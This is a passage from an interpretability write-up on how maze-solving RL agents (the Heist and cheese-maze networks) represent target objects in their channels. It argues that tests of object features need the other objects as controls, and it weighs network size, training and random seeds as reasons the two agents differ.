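Even the Sokoban network has some channels that several objects share. Taufeeque and colleagues list one whose activity rises for target squares and falls for boxes and the player, so someone who checked only the target squares would have called it a target channel.

### Looking for a blue key feature

An investigator who expects the Heist agent to have a blue key feature could easily think they had found one. If they moved the blue key around an otherwise unchanged maze, as researchers did with the cheese, the activity of several channels would follow it. The screen patches that most excite such a channel might all show blue keys, just as buzzsaws filled the display for a CoinRun direction that also responded to platforms. Clamping the activity at the blue key's position would make the agent avoid the key, which would seem to confirm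 that the channel represents blue keys.

The label would be wrong even though all of those observations were correct. Someone would discover the mistake only by moving the green key, or clamping the activity at the gem, and seeing the same effect. So a test of a feature for one object needs the other objects as controls. Most of the maze and grid-world experiments used random channels or random vectors as controls, which would not have caught this error.

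Someone who trusted the label and deleted the "blue key channels" to make the agent ignore blue keys would probably damage its pursuit of all four objects. A network with this kind of code may also have no single feature that holds the current target. The target would depend on how several levels of activity compare with the thresholds of later layers, and no channel would need to be active for "blue key" and silent for "green key".

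### Why the cheese maze looked different

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese, and nothing in their experiments suggested that the channels tracked anything more general. However, cheese was the only object in those mazes, so moving it could not show whether a channel represents cheese specifically or any place worth going to. Some of the apparent difference between the two agents may therefore come from the tests rather than the networks.

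The red gem experiment shows that a cheese-trained agent does not carry every object's position forward equally, but that agent had never been rewarded for reaching a gem. The Heist agent has a use for all four of its objects, and it needs to find a route to each of them and walk there. Using the same channels to mark each destination lets it learn navigation once. On this view, both networks mark places to go, and training determines which objects they mark.

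Differences in network size and task could also matter. The cheese network has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections, three times as many layers as the Heist network, and a larger network may have more capacity to represent objects separately. The cheese task also never requires the agent to finish with one target and move on to another, so it doesn't require activity that fades once the agent has dealt with a location.

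The Heist findings come from one game and mostly from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Agents that differ only in random seed can prefer different objects, as the experiments with coloured lines and gems showed, so another Heist agent might encode its targets differently or visit them in another order. Training the same network on mazes with one, two and four kinds of target, using several seeds for each, would test whether the shared code already appears with two kinds.
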